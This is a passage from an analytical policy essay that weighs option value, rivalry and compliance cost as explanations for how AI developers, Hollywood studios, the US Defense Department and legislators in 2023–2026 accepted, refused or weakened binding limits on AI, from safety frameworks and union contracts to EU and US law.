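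Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, builds the allowance for rivals into its threshold, so it needs no explicit escape clause. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that the company could not mitigate. Once a rival's model can do the same harm, Meta's model is no longer unique and the promise lapses without an announcement. Of these clauses, Meta's is the hardest for an outsider to monitor and OpenAI's is the easiest.

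### Option value, rivalry or cost

The escape clauses above depend on what competitors do, which suggests that rivalry is the main motive for weakening the strictest promises. If developers mainly wanted to wait for news about what AI is worth, they would write clauses that depend on that news, such as a right to withdraw from a limit if a use proved far more valuable than expected. Anthropic's revisions also fit this explanation. It widened its escape clause in 2024 to cover careless rivals, and in 2026 it dropped its unconditional pause but kept a version that applies when rivals are behind or equally careful.

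The waiting period gives a rough measure of the motive. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait on its own and proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, so its own wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long. A firm that objected only to the burden of waiting would not propose the longer period. However, Anthropic gives up little by recommending a law that may never pass, and its promises about competitors rarely constrain it. Its support for a specific bill would be stronger evidence.

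Compliance costs seem to better explain the testing and security changes of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic knew what these rules required because it was already working under them, and it relaxed the ones it had missed or was about to meet in full. Cost alone can explain a longer interval between tests, without rivals or uncertainty about AI's value. Under the clause about better safeguards elsewhere, Anthropic promises to copy only those it could adopt at similar or lower cost. The costs at stake were probably small compared with those of a pause.

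Option value best explains why Anthropic refuses to promise a pause but pauses anyway. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. The pretraining delay was another voluntary pause. A firm that cared only about this year's profit would not pause, and a firm in an all-out race could not risk pausing alone. A firm that values the right to decide each time could refuse to promise a pause and still choose to pause.

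The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley, who defended the company, believed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling behind, and the pause would also be consistent with rivalry.

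Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Investors did not appear to see the delay as expensive, but the rise may have had little to do with the pause, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the preceding weekend. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This takes them away from other work, though the company could reverse it more easily than a published promise.

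The pretraining delay meets part of Adner and Levinthal's narrower test for a real option. It has a purpose and a decision date in January, which is more than the Hollywood studios offered the writers in 2023, but it has no public standard for how secure or how well aligned the next model must be before training begins. Amodei also writes that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. If Anthropic resumes in January, outsiders will be able to check the decision only if the company publishes the standard it applied. Without that standard, they will be in much the same position as they were under the blank levels of 2023.

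## AI limits in labour and procurement contracts

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy because nobody else had signed it. A Hollywood studio has less freedom to change a union contract, because the union can take a breach to arbitration and the terms hold until the contract expires. Contracts are therefore better evidence of what firms do when a limit on AI will bind them. In Hollywood, both sides also published their positions during the talks, so outsiders can see what the studios refused and when they gave way.

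### What the writers asked for and what they got

In spring 2023 the writers' union proposed bans on AI writing and on training AI with members' scripts. The WGA's status chart of 1 May also lists a demand that studios not treat AI output as source material. A writer who adapts a novel usually earns less than one who invents a story, and may lose "separated rights", such as claims to sequel payments, which the contract reserves for a story's creator. If an AI draft counted as source material, a studio could generate a rough story for almost nothing and pay a writer only to adapt it.

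The studios rejected all three AI proposals and offered annual meetings instead. They responded similarly when the union asked for a guaranteed second paid draft for lower-paid screenwriters, rejecting the request and offering meetings to educate their executives about unpaid work. The studios did not need to wait for new information about unpaid work, so their offer of meetings on AI is weak evidence that they were waiting to learn more.

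Three days later, on 4 May, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, gave its reasons in a statement (AMPTP, 2023). It wrote that AI "requires a lot more discussion". It said that writers wanted to use AI themselves without any change in how the industry decides credits, which was complicated because nobody can copyright AI-generated material. It also said that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI material could not earn a writing credit. Negotiators could settle these legal questions in the text of a contract. The alliance did not say when it would decide or what it would have to learn first, so its position fails Adner and Levinthal's narrower test for a real option.

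On 11 August, 99 days after that statement, the studios made a full offer on AI. The studios' alliance, AMPTP, called the AI terms unprecedented in its press release, *Proposed Package Addresses WGA’s Most Significant Priorities* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that scripts written by AI would not count as "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers. The studios also promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The union rejected the package. The two sides exchanged new AI proposals on 16 and 17 August, and AMPTP later claimed that they were close on AI and blamed the union for the deadlock over staffing.

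The strikes are the likelier reason for the change, because the studios are unlikely to have learned much about the value of AI in 14 weeks. The writers had been on strike since 2 May and the actors had joined them on 14 July, which made refusing more expensive.

Under the agreement of 25 September 2023 that ended the strike, AI output is neither literary material nor source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit, pay or separated rights. A studio cannot require writers to use AI, and it must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

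The agreement did not settle whether the studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The studios did not promise to stop, and the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the union kept the ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

### What the studios gave up

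The union had asked for a ban on AI writing, but the agreement lets a studio use a model to draft a story and give it to a writer. The studio must then pay and credit the writer as if the draft did not exist. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm facing a costly strike would prefer a similar payment contract to a ban.

Copyright law probably reduced what the studios lost by accepting these terms. If nobody can copyright AI text, a studio that wants to own its script needs a human writer anyway. The studios' statement in May implied that AI could not earn a credit under the old contract, so they gave up something they had little hope of using. This fits Myers's point that a firm loses little by giving up a choice it would rarely make.

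The studios conceded limits on narrow, unprofitable uses of AI but refused a limit on training. A studio may one day license its large library of scripts to an AI company or use it to build its own system, and in 2023 nobody knew what either would be worth or whether the courts would allow it. A firm that values its options should concede the narrow uses and keep the uncertain one that might become very valuable. But a firm that simply forecast a large profit from its library would also have refused a limit on training, so the refusal alone does not show which motive the studios had.

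Rivalry cannot explain much of the refusal. The alliance bargains for the studios together, and the companies listed in the 2026 contract include Amazon Studios, Apple Development, Paramount and Columbia. A limit in this contract therefore binds most of a studio's main competitors too, much as a commitment conditional on competitors accepting the same limit would. Video platforms and foreign producers outside the contract could still gain from it, but the studios did not mention them in their published reasons.

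### Directors, actors and the contracts of 2026

The Directors Guild of America settled in June 2023 without a strike. Its contract, which ran to 30 June 2026, confirmed that AI is not a person and that generative AI cannot take over members' duties. Employers that wanted to use generative AI on creative elements of a production were mainly required to consult the director.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike until November 2023. The resulting contract distinguished digital replicas, which copy a particular performer, from synthetic performers, which generative AI creates without copying anyone in particular. A producer needed the performer's consent to make a replica and had to pay for its use. To use a synthetic performer in a human role, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain over payment.

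Both unions that struck in 2023 signed new contracts in 2026. The writers' memorandum of agreement, dated 4 April (WGA, 2026), adds one AI duty. A studio must notify the union in writing if it sells another company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on the writers' work so that the system can produce new material. If the union asks, the studio must meet it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

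This clause does not cover a studio that trains its own system, licenses scripts to a sister company or helps build a tool for private use. It sets no deadline for the notice, so the union may hear of a licence only after the studio has signed it. The union can ask for money but cannot block a licence.

In SAG-AFTRA's four-year agreement with the studios, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the production, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define this phrase. But a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides cannot agree, the union may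 take the case to arbitration and ask for more in damages than the producer would have paid an actor.

A producer's decision to replace an actor depends partly on the size of the possible damages. Suppose a producer gains 50 by replacing an actor who would have earned 40. If the arbitrator could award only the lost wage, the producer would go ahead and keep 10. If the arbitrator might award 60, the producer would probably hire the actor. An undefined standard still leaves producers free to argue for a use that later proves valuable, but they don't know how much they will have to pay if they lose.

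| Issue | Contracts of 2023 | Contracts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' pay and credit when a studio uses AI | AI text cannot reduce either | The same |
| Training on scripts | Not settled; the union may challenge it | Not settled; notice of some paid licences, and talks if the union asks |
| Studios' plans for AI in writing | Meetings twice a year if the union asks | The same |
| Synthetic performers in human roles | Notice and bargaining | Only for "significant additional value", with possible damages |
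| End of the writers' contract | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2030 |
| End of the actors' contract | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2030 |

The WGA writes in its summary for members that the new contract keeps all the protections of 2023. The actors approved theirs with 91.4 per cent of the vote, according to Screen Daily. The AI rules on synthetic performers became stricter, but on training the studios agreed only to inform and consult.

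### What the length of a contract is worth

Hollywood contracts usually last three years, which limits what a studio gives up by agreeing to restrict AI. A short contract protects the studio more when the technology is improving, because the later years are worth more. Suppose the right to use AI is worth 1 in the first year of a contract and doubles in value every year after that. A studio then gives up 7 under a three-year ban, 15 under a four-year ban and 31 under a five-year ban, so the fourth year is worth more than the first three together. A firm that expects AI to improve quickly and fears being tied down should fight hard for a short contract.

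The writers' 2023 contract ran for only 31 months because it began after the strike but ended on the normal three-year date. The next one runs for four years, which ABC7's *WGA, producers reach tentative agreement on four-year contract* (2026) describes as one year longer than the standard deal. The studios wanted five, according to a small trade site, Italy Meets Hollywood, whose *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) calls the extra year the union's main concession in return for health funding. The companies will provide $280 million in new money over the contract, according to the union's summary. The health fund needed it because fewer writers had work and medical costs were rising by 13 per cent a year.

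The studios accepted the AI clauses for four years and apparently asked for five. If the clauses had been expensive limits, the studios should have wanted them to expire soon. The simplest explanation is that the clauses on pay and credit cost them little. The health money and an extra year without a strike may instead have outweighed a real cost.

A long contract also protects the studios' remaining freedom to use AI. Unions normally give up the right to strike during a contract, and under the 2026 memorandum neither side can formally ask for talks on a replacement until the end of January 2030. Until then, the writers can ask about a training licence but cannot threaten a strike to win a share of the proceeds. By 2030 the studios may have trained or licensed whatever they wanted, which the writers will find hard to reverse.

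The short contracts of 2023 helped the unions on AI. If those contracts had lasted five years, the actors would have had only a right to notice and bargaining over synthetic performers until 2028, however good the technology became. Instead, they renegotiated in 2026 and got a stricter rule. The writers' union's published summary shows no loss of AI protections at renewal. A short contract could also have helped the studios if AI writing had proved so useful that they wanted to pay to remove the rules on credit, but they do not seem to have tried to do so.

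### Were the studios waiting for information or for leverage?

The rival explanation is that the studios refused AI limits in spring 2023 because they expected AI to weaken the writers. Their offer of meetings with no decision attached fits this explanation well. So does the timing of their concessions, which came after the strike rather than after any discovery about AI. It also fits that they wanted a longer contract in 2026, since that would delay the next date on which the writers could strike.

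If the studios had become much stronger, they would probably have tried to loosen the AI rules when the contracts came up for renewal. The protections stayed, and those for actors grew. The writers did settle in 2026 without a strike and accepted higher health insurance premiums, which suggests they were weaker than in 2023. However, the union attributes its difficulties to medical costs and a shrinking industry with fewer jobs. The contracts cannot show how much of any loss of bargaining power came from AI.

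Option value explains which terms the studios refused better than it explains how they refused them. They gave way on credit and pay, where keeping their options open on AI offered little profit, and held on to training, where the gain was uncertain. But a firm with a real option has to decide at some point. Three years after the first refusal, the studios had neither secured the union's agreement to train on scripts nor accepted a limit on training in return for concessions. That could mean that the legal and commercial uncertainty has not cleared, or that the uncertainty suits them.

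The price of the AI terms would help to separate these motives, but the parties never published one. In May 2023 the union estimated that all its proposals together were worth $429 million a year to writers and the studios' offer $86 million, but its chart has no separate figure for AI. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the studios would have accepted in exchange for a training ban with the profit they could reasonably expect from training.

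### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Workers asked for limits on AI use in Hollywood, but in 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, asked a customer, the US Defense Department, to accept them. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without contractual restrictions, and Anthropic refused to drop two of them.

The main record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person directing it. The Department accepted these terms at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret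 security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

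On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

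The talks were continuing on 4 March, when Anthropic received formal notice of the designation. That day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Department, emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile party in the memorandum that justified the designation.

Anthropic sued under two laws, with opposite results so far. The district court in California found that the administration had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic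 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The other case concerns a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department on 25 September. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant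 the request because it has reversed three similar rulings since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

### Why a customer would refuse two narrow limits

The Department had accepted the two prohibitions for more than a year, then found them intolerable. Option value could explain this change. As models improve, a military is more likely to want to use them in ways its contract forbids, so a limit that had no practical effect in 2024 may constrain it in 2026.

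However, Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, and Hegseth stressed that other vendors were available. Suppose the Department saw a one-in-five chance of wanting a prohibited use, which would be worth 100 with Claude and 90 with the next best model. The limits would then reduce the Department's expected value by only 2. To avoid this small loss, it gave up every permitted use of Claude, although Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities".

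The refusal makes more sense if the Department was protecting its position with all its suppliers. If every developer insisted on the same prohibitions, the Department would have no substitute, and in the example the cost would rise from 2 to 20. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged others to ask for one, and Hegseth's order of 9 January had already ruled out exceptions. On this reading, a limit costs the Department more when all its suppliers impose it, whereas it costs a racing developer less when all its rivals adopt it.

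The Department also feared a form of hold-up. Michael claimed in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Under such a rule, officers could have had to wait for the company's answer in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage terms. It also found that the company cannot see how the military uses Claude, and cannot change or switch off a model once the military has it. Because the prohibitions were only contract terms, ignoring them in an emergency might have broken the contract but would not have cut off the Department's access to Claude.

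The Department seems less likely than the Hollywood studios to have refused because it expected its position to strengthen. The studios wanted to talk later, but the Department set a deadline three days away. It behaved like a buyer that thought its position was already strong, with rival suppliers ready and legal powers that no ordinary customer has. That position may since have weakened. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency, part of the Department, began to use it while the designation was still in force.

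A different offer might have shown what the Department wanted. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough, so the two sides could have agreed on a prohibition that would lapse once a model passed tests the Department helped design. A customer that only wanted to keep a future use open would have lost little by agreeing to it. Surveillance would have been harder to settle this way, because Anthropic objected to gaps in the law, and more capable models make those gaps more serious.

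## Firms' positions on binding AI law

A firm cannot opt out of a law the way Anthropic could walk away from its Defense Department contract. But a law also binds rivals, so a firm that opposes one loses its best excuse for refusing a pledge, which is that its rivals would not be bound.

A firm's response to a triggered rule, which takes effect only if a stated condition is met, is a clue to its motive. Suppose a government wants to ban the AI use in the earlier example, which will turn out next year to be worth either +100 or -60. An outright ban costs the firm 50. If the ban takes effect only when tests find the use harmful, and the chance of that is one in five, the expected cost falls to 10. A firm that wants to wait for the facts should much prefer the triggered rule, and should accept it in exchange for anything worth more than 10. If the firm never wants to be bound, it will oppose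 the triggered rule too, or accept only a condition it expects never to be met.

Dangerous uses can also be profitable, however. If only uses that would have been profitable fail the tests, the same one-in-five chance of a ban costs the firm 20 on average, because each ban then destroys a gain of 100. Developers face this problem with AI that speeds up AI research, which is both dangerous and valuable. A firm's opposition to one particular trigger therefore proves little, but a firm that is waiting to learn something should be able to name a trigger it would accept.

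### Europe: a code signed and a deadline moved

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, three weeks after the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, though Google complained that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright terms.

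Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act despite refusing to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. By refusing, it kept the right to choose how to prove compliance but could expect closer attention from regulators. That right is a small option, so dislike of the code's terms explains the refusal better than the value of waiting does. xAI made much the same choice as the Hollywood studios. It accepted duties concerning unlikely disasters and kept its freedom over training data, which it uses every day.

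The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They had a fair complaint, because the standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which the duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a backstop date if that came first.

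Parliament and the member states removed the trigger and made the backstop dates the deadlines. According to The National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models mostly used the earlier dates to prepare rather than to lobby, since their duties began on time and most large developers signed the code. Mistral did both, joining the call for a pause and announcing in the same month that it would sign. For high-risk uses, lobbying is easy to document but preparation is not, because companies do not have to publish what they spend on compliance. Firms had good reason to hold back, because money spent on meeting a rule is hard to recover. Once a delay looks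 likely, a firm gains by waiting to see whether it comes. Every firm that waits also strengthens the case for delay, because legislators hesitate to enforce rules that few companies can meet.

The new deadlines will make the motive easier to see. If the standards are available in 2027 and the same companies still ask for another pause, the missing standards were probably not their main concern.

### California's two bills

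California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic first asked legislators to cut back the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

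A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois added independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

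A law that mirrors what firms already do requires little change from them, so their acceptance of SB 53 is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that changed their behaviour. Such a law can also leave the least careful firm's behaviour almost unchanged. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

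### The push to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that, as Bullock puts it, would have replaced most AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing". The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it. That spring, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws, combined with a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

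Political spending divided along the same lines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigns against state AI rules. Meta set up its own fund, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

xAI went to court. In April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which is aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, an article for a legal group that favours free markets, recounts how quickly the law fell. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days after that the court blocked it. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. Musk's company has therefore supported rules about catastrophe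 and fought rules about everyday use, in Colorado as in Europe.

The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Its recommendations would still let states enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and child safety, according to *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would set federal rules on transparency and audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thinks its federal rules are the best yet proposed but opposes passing the draft as written because he considers the override too broad. He also notes that the draft sets no clear consequence for a developer whose auditor finds its safeguards inadequate.

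### Two proposals from developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, eight days apart. Both plans would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to outside review. They differ on whether the government could stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test the most capable models before public release. The tests would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. With the federal system in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

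Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the tests would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with releases. If it could finish three tests while developers released five models, two would go out without a completed federal test. Khan also warns that state rules could vanish before the federal ones work, because Congress can override state laws in a day, but methods for measuring risks such as loss of control do not yet exist. OpenAI's text puts the federal framework first, but legislators might override the state laws, which is easier, and postpone the rest.

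The framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. Anthropic's options for dealing with dangerous models include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. It suggests legislators could start with lighter powers and strengthen them as models advance. It also says Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported this condition on the day Anthropic published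 the framework.

Anthropic came to favor stricter law as its models improved. In 2024 it wanted to limit what a state could do before harm occurred, but two years later it proposed ways to stop a release. A firm that had been waiting for evidence of danger would be expected to make this change once it had that evidence, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI went from supporting a voluntary partnership in 2025 to supporting compulsory tests in 2026, but it did not support letting anyone act on a bad result.

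### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

The federal government chose voluntary measures instead. An executive order of early June 2026 set up a programme in which developers may submit advanced models for security testing up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had wanted a civilian body in charge, but the order gave the job to the National Security Agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). In the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the commentator Goryachev says that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

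Developers learned within days that "voluntary" could mean little in practice. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it for all users. Bullock describes this as an improvised licensing system that relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

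1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it carries no penalties. The companies agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, without stating what would justify doing so. Like the Hollywood studios' 2023 offer of annual meetings, the accord sets no date for a decision and specifies no finding that would lead to one. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, both called it a start (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*; Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally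 binding' safety commitments*). Their companies had taken opposite sides on nearly every law described above, so the fact that both could sign the accord reveals almost nothing about either company's position.

### Why some developers ask for a law

A firm that would never hold back alone can still benefit from a law that holds back its rivals too. In the earlier example of a race, a law that made both firms wait would be worth 10 to each. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI during 2026. This motive fits Anthropic's framework, some versions of which could delay a release, and Amodei's later essay proposing a speed limit. It fits OpenAI's blueprint less well, because a test that cannot stop a release leaves each developer with the same reason to release first. OpenAI does, however,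 want CAISI to inform later decisions about the pace of development.

OpenAI most often gives certainty as its reason for supporting federal rules. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), warns in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and use up money that start-ups could spend on safety, and urges states to copy one another until Congress acts. If compliance costs a developer 10 to build into a product now and 40 to add later, the developer should build it in now whenever the chance of a law is above one in four. The law would then add no further cost. Support for federal rules should therefore rise as they become more likely, and OpenAI's support did rise as states passed their laws.

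But a company can get certainty from having no law as well as from having one. A reliable promise never to make any rules would also save the developer the 10, and the 2025 moratorium came close to offering that for state rules. A company that cites certainty could sincerely want either outcome, so what it wants Congress to put in place of the state laws is better evidence of its position.

Critics suspect a third motive, that large developers want rules because rules burden small firms more. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent at one earning $20 billion. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it caught up with the leaders, and notes that OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be or who would pay. Anthropic's thresholds are evidence against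 this motive in its case, since a company that wanted to burden start-ups would not exempt those with modest revenue and research budgets. Its plan would place more of a burden on a large rival that discloses little, such as xAI. None of this is direct evidence of intent, because a sincere safety rule would also cost careless firms more.

The events of 2026 gave developers another reason to favor binding law, since it also limits the government. Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, possibly only through a court, and would forbid it from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' test results or capabilities. Anthropic published the framework three months after the Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and two days before the export controls. OpenAI's Lehane makes a milder version of the same complaint,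 objecting to an "undefined federal process" as well as to the patchwork of state laws.

### What each position would accept

The table compares five positions by what would start the binding part and whether it could keep an AI system off the market.

| Position | What would start the binding part | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Backers of the 2025 moratorium | Nothing | No |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Nothing stated | No |
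| OpenAI, June 2026 | Enactment for reports and audits; CAISI's readiness for tests | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Enactment for reports and evaluators; advancing capabilities could justify stronger powers | Yes, under some options |
| European Commission's first Omnibus proposal | Finished standards, or a backstop date | Yes |

Companies that lobbied for the moratorium come closest to wanting never to be bound, at least by the states. Option value could partly explain their position, since a later Congress could still have passed a federal law, which many of them said they preferred. Whether they now support such a law is a test of that explanation. Meta's record is the hardest to explain this way, because it opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and paid for a campaign against state rules. Zuckerberg's remark that the accord is only a start would be more convincing if Meta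 named the test result that should lead to the next step.

OpenAI had said since 2024 that safety rules should be federal, and when a federal draft appeared, it called the draft a productive step and many of its provisions worthy of support, as a firm would if its condition were sincere. Its trigger, CAISI's readiness, is less convincing because it depends on budgets and hiring, not on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with developers to create the methods for measuring self-improving AI, and nothing in its blueprint requires a limit after a bad result. OpenAI seems willing to accept binding rules on disclosure but not on release.

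Congress could test this with a modest amendment that let CAISI block a model only if the model crossed a danger level fixed in advance and lacked the agreed safeguards. OpenAI's policy already calls for safeguards at such levels, with an escape clause in case a rival goes ahead without them. The law would bind that rival too, at least within the United States, so OpenAI would give up little freedom that its policy now allows. If it still refused to support the amendment, the most likely reasons would be distrust of the government's judgement, for which the events of June 2026 give some grounds, or a wish to keep the final decision on release regardless of test results.

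Anthropic accepts the most regulation, but the most expensive part of its plan is a list of options, and legislators could choose the mildest. It also loses less than its rivals from the rest of the plan, because it already publishes risk reports and pays for some outside reviews. How much it would give up by supporting a bill that includes a power to block releases depends on whether its own models would be the first to trigger that power.

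Both plans cover a narrow range of harm. OpenAI's covers only severe risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and Khan notes that it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most existing AI regulation. Anthropic's plan lists equally few risks, though it would leave states free to deal with the others. A ban on helping with biological weapons would cost developers little, because none of them plans to sell such help. Limits on replacing staff or on training data would apply to uses that may prove very profitable, and even the developers that ask for a law have not proposed a trigger for those limits.

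## Policy designs that make commitment cheaper

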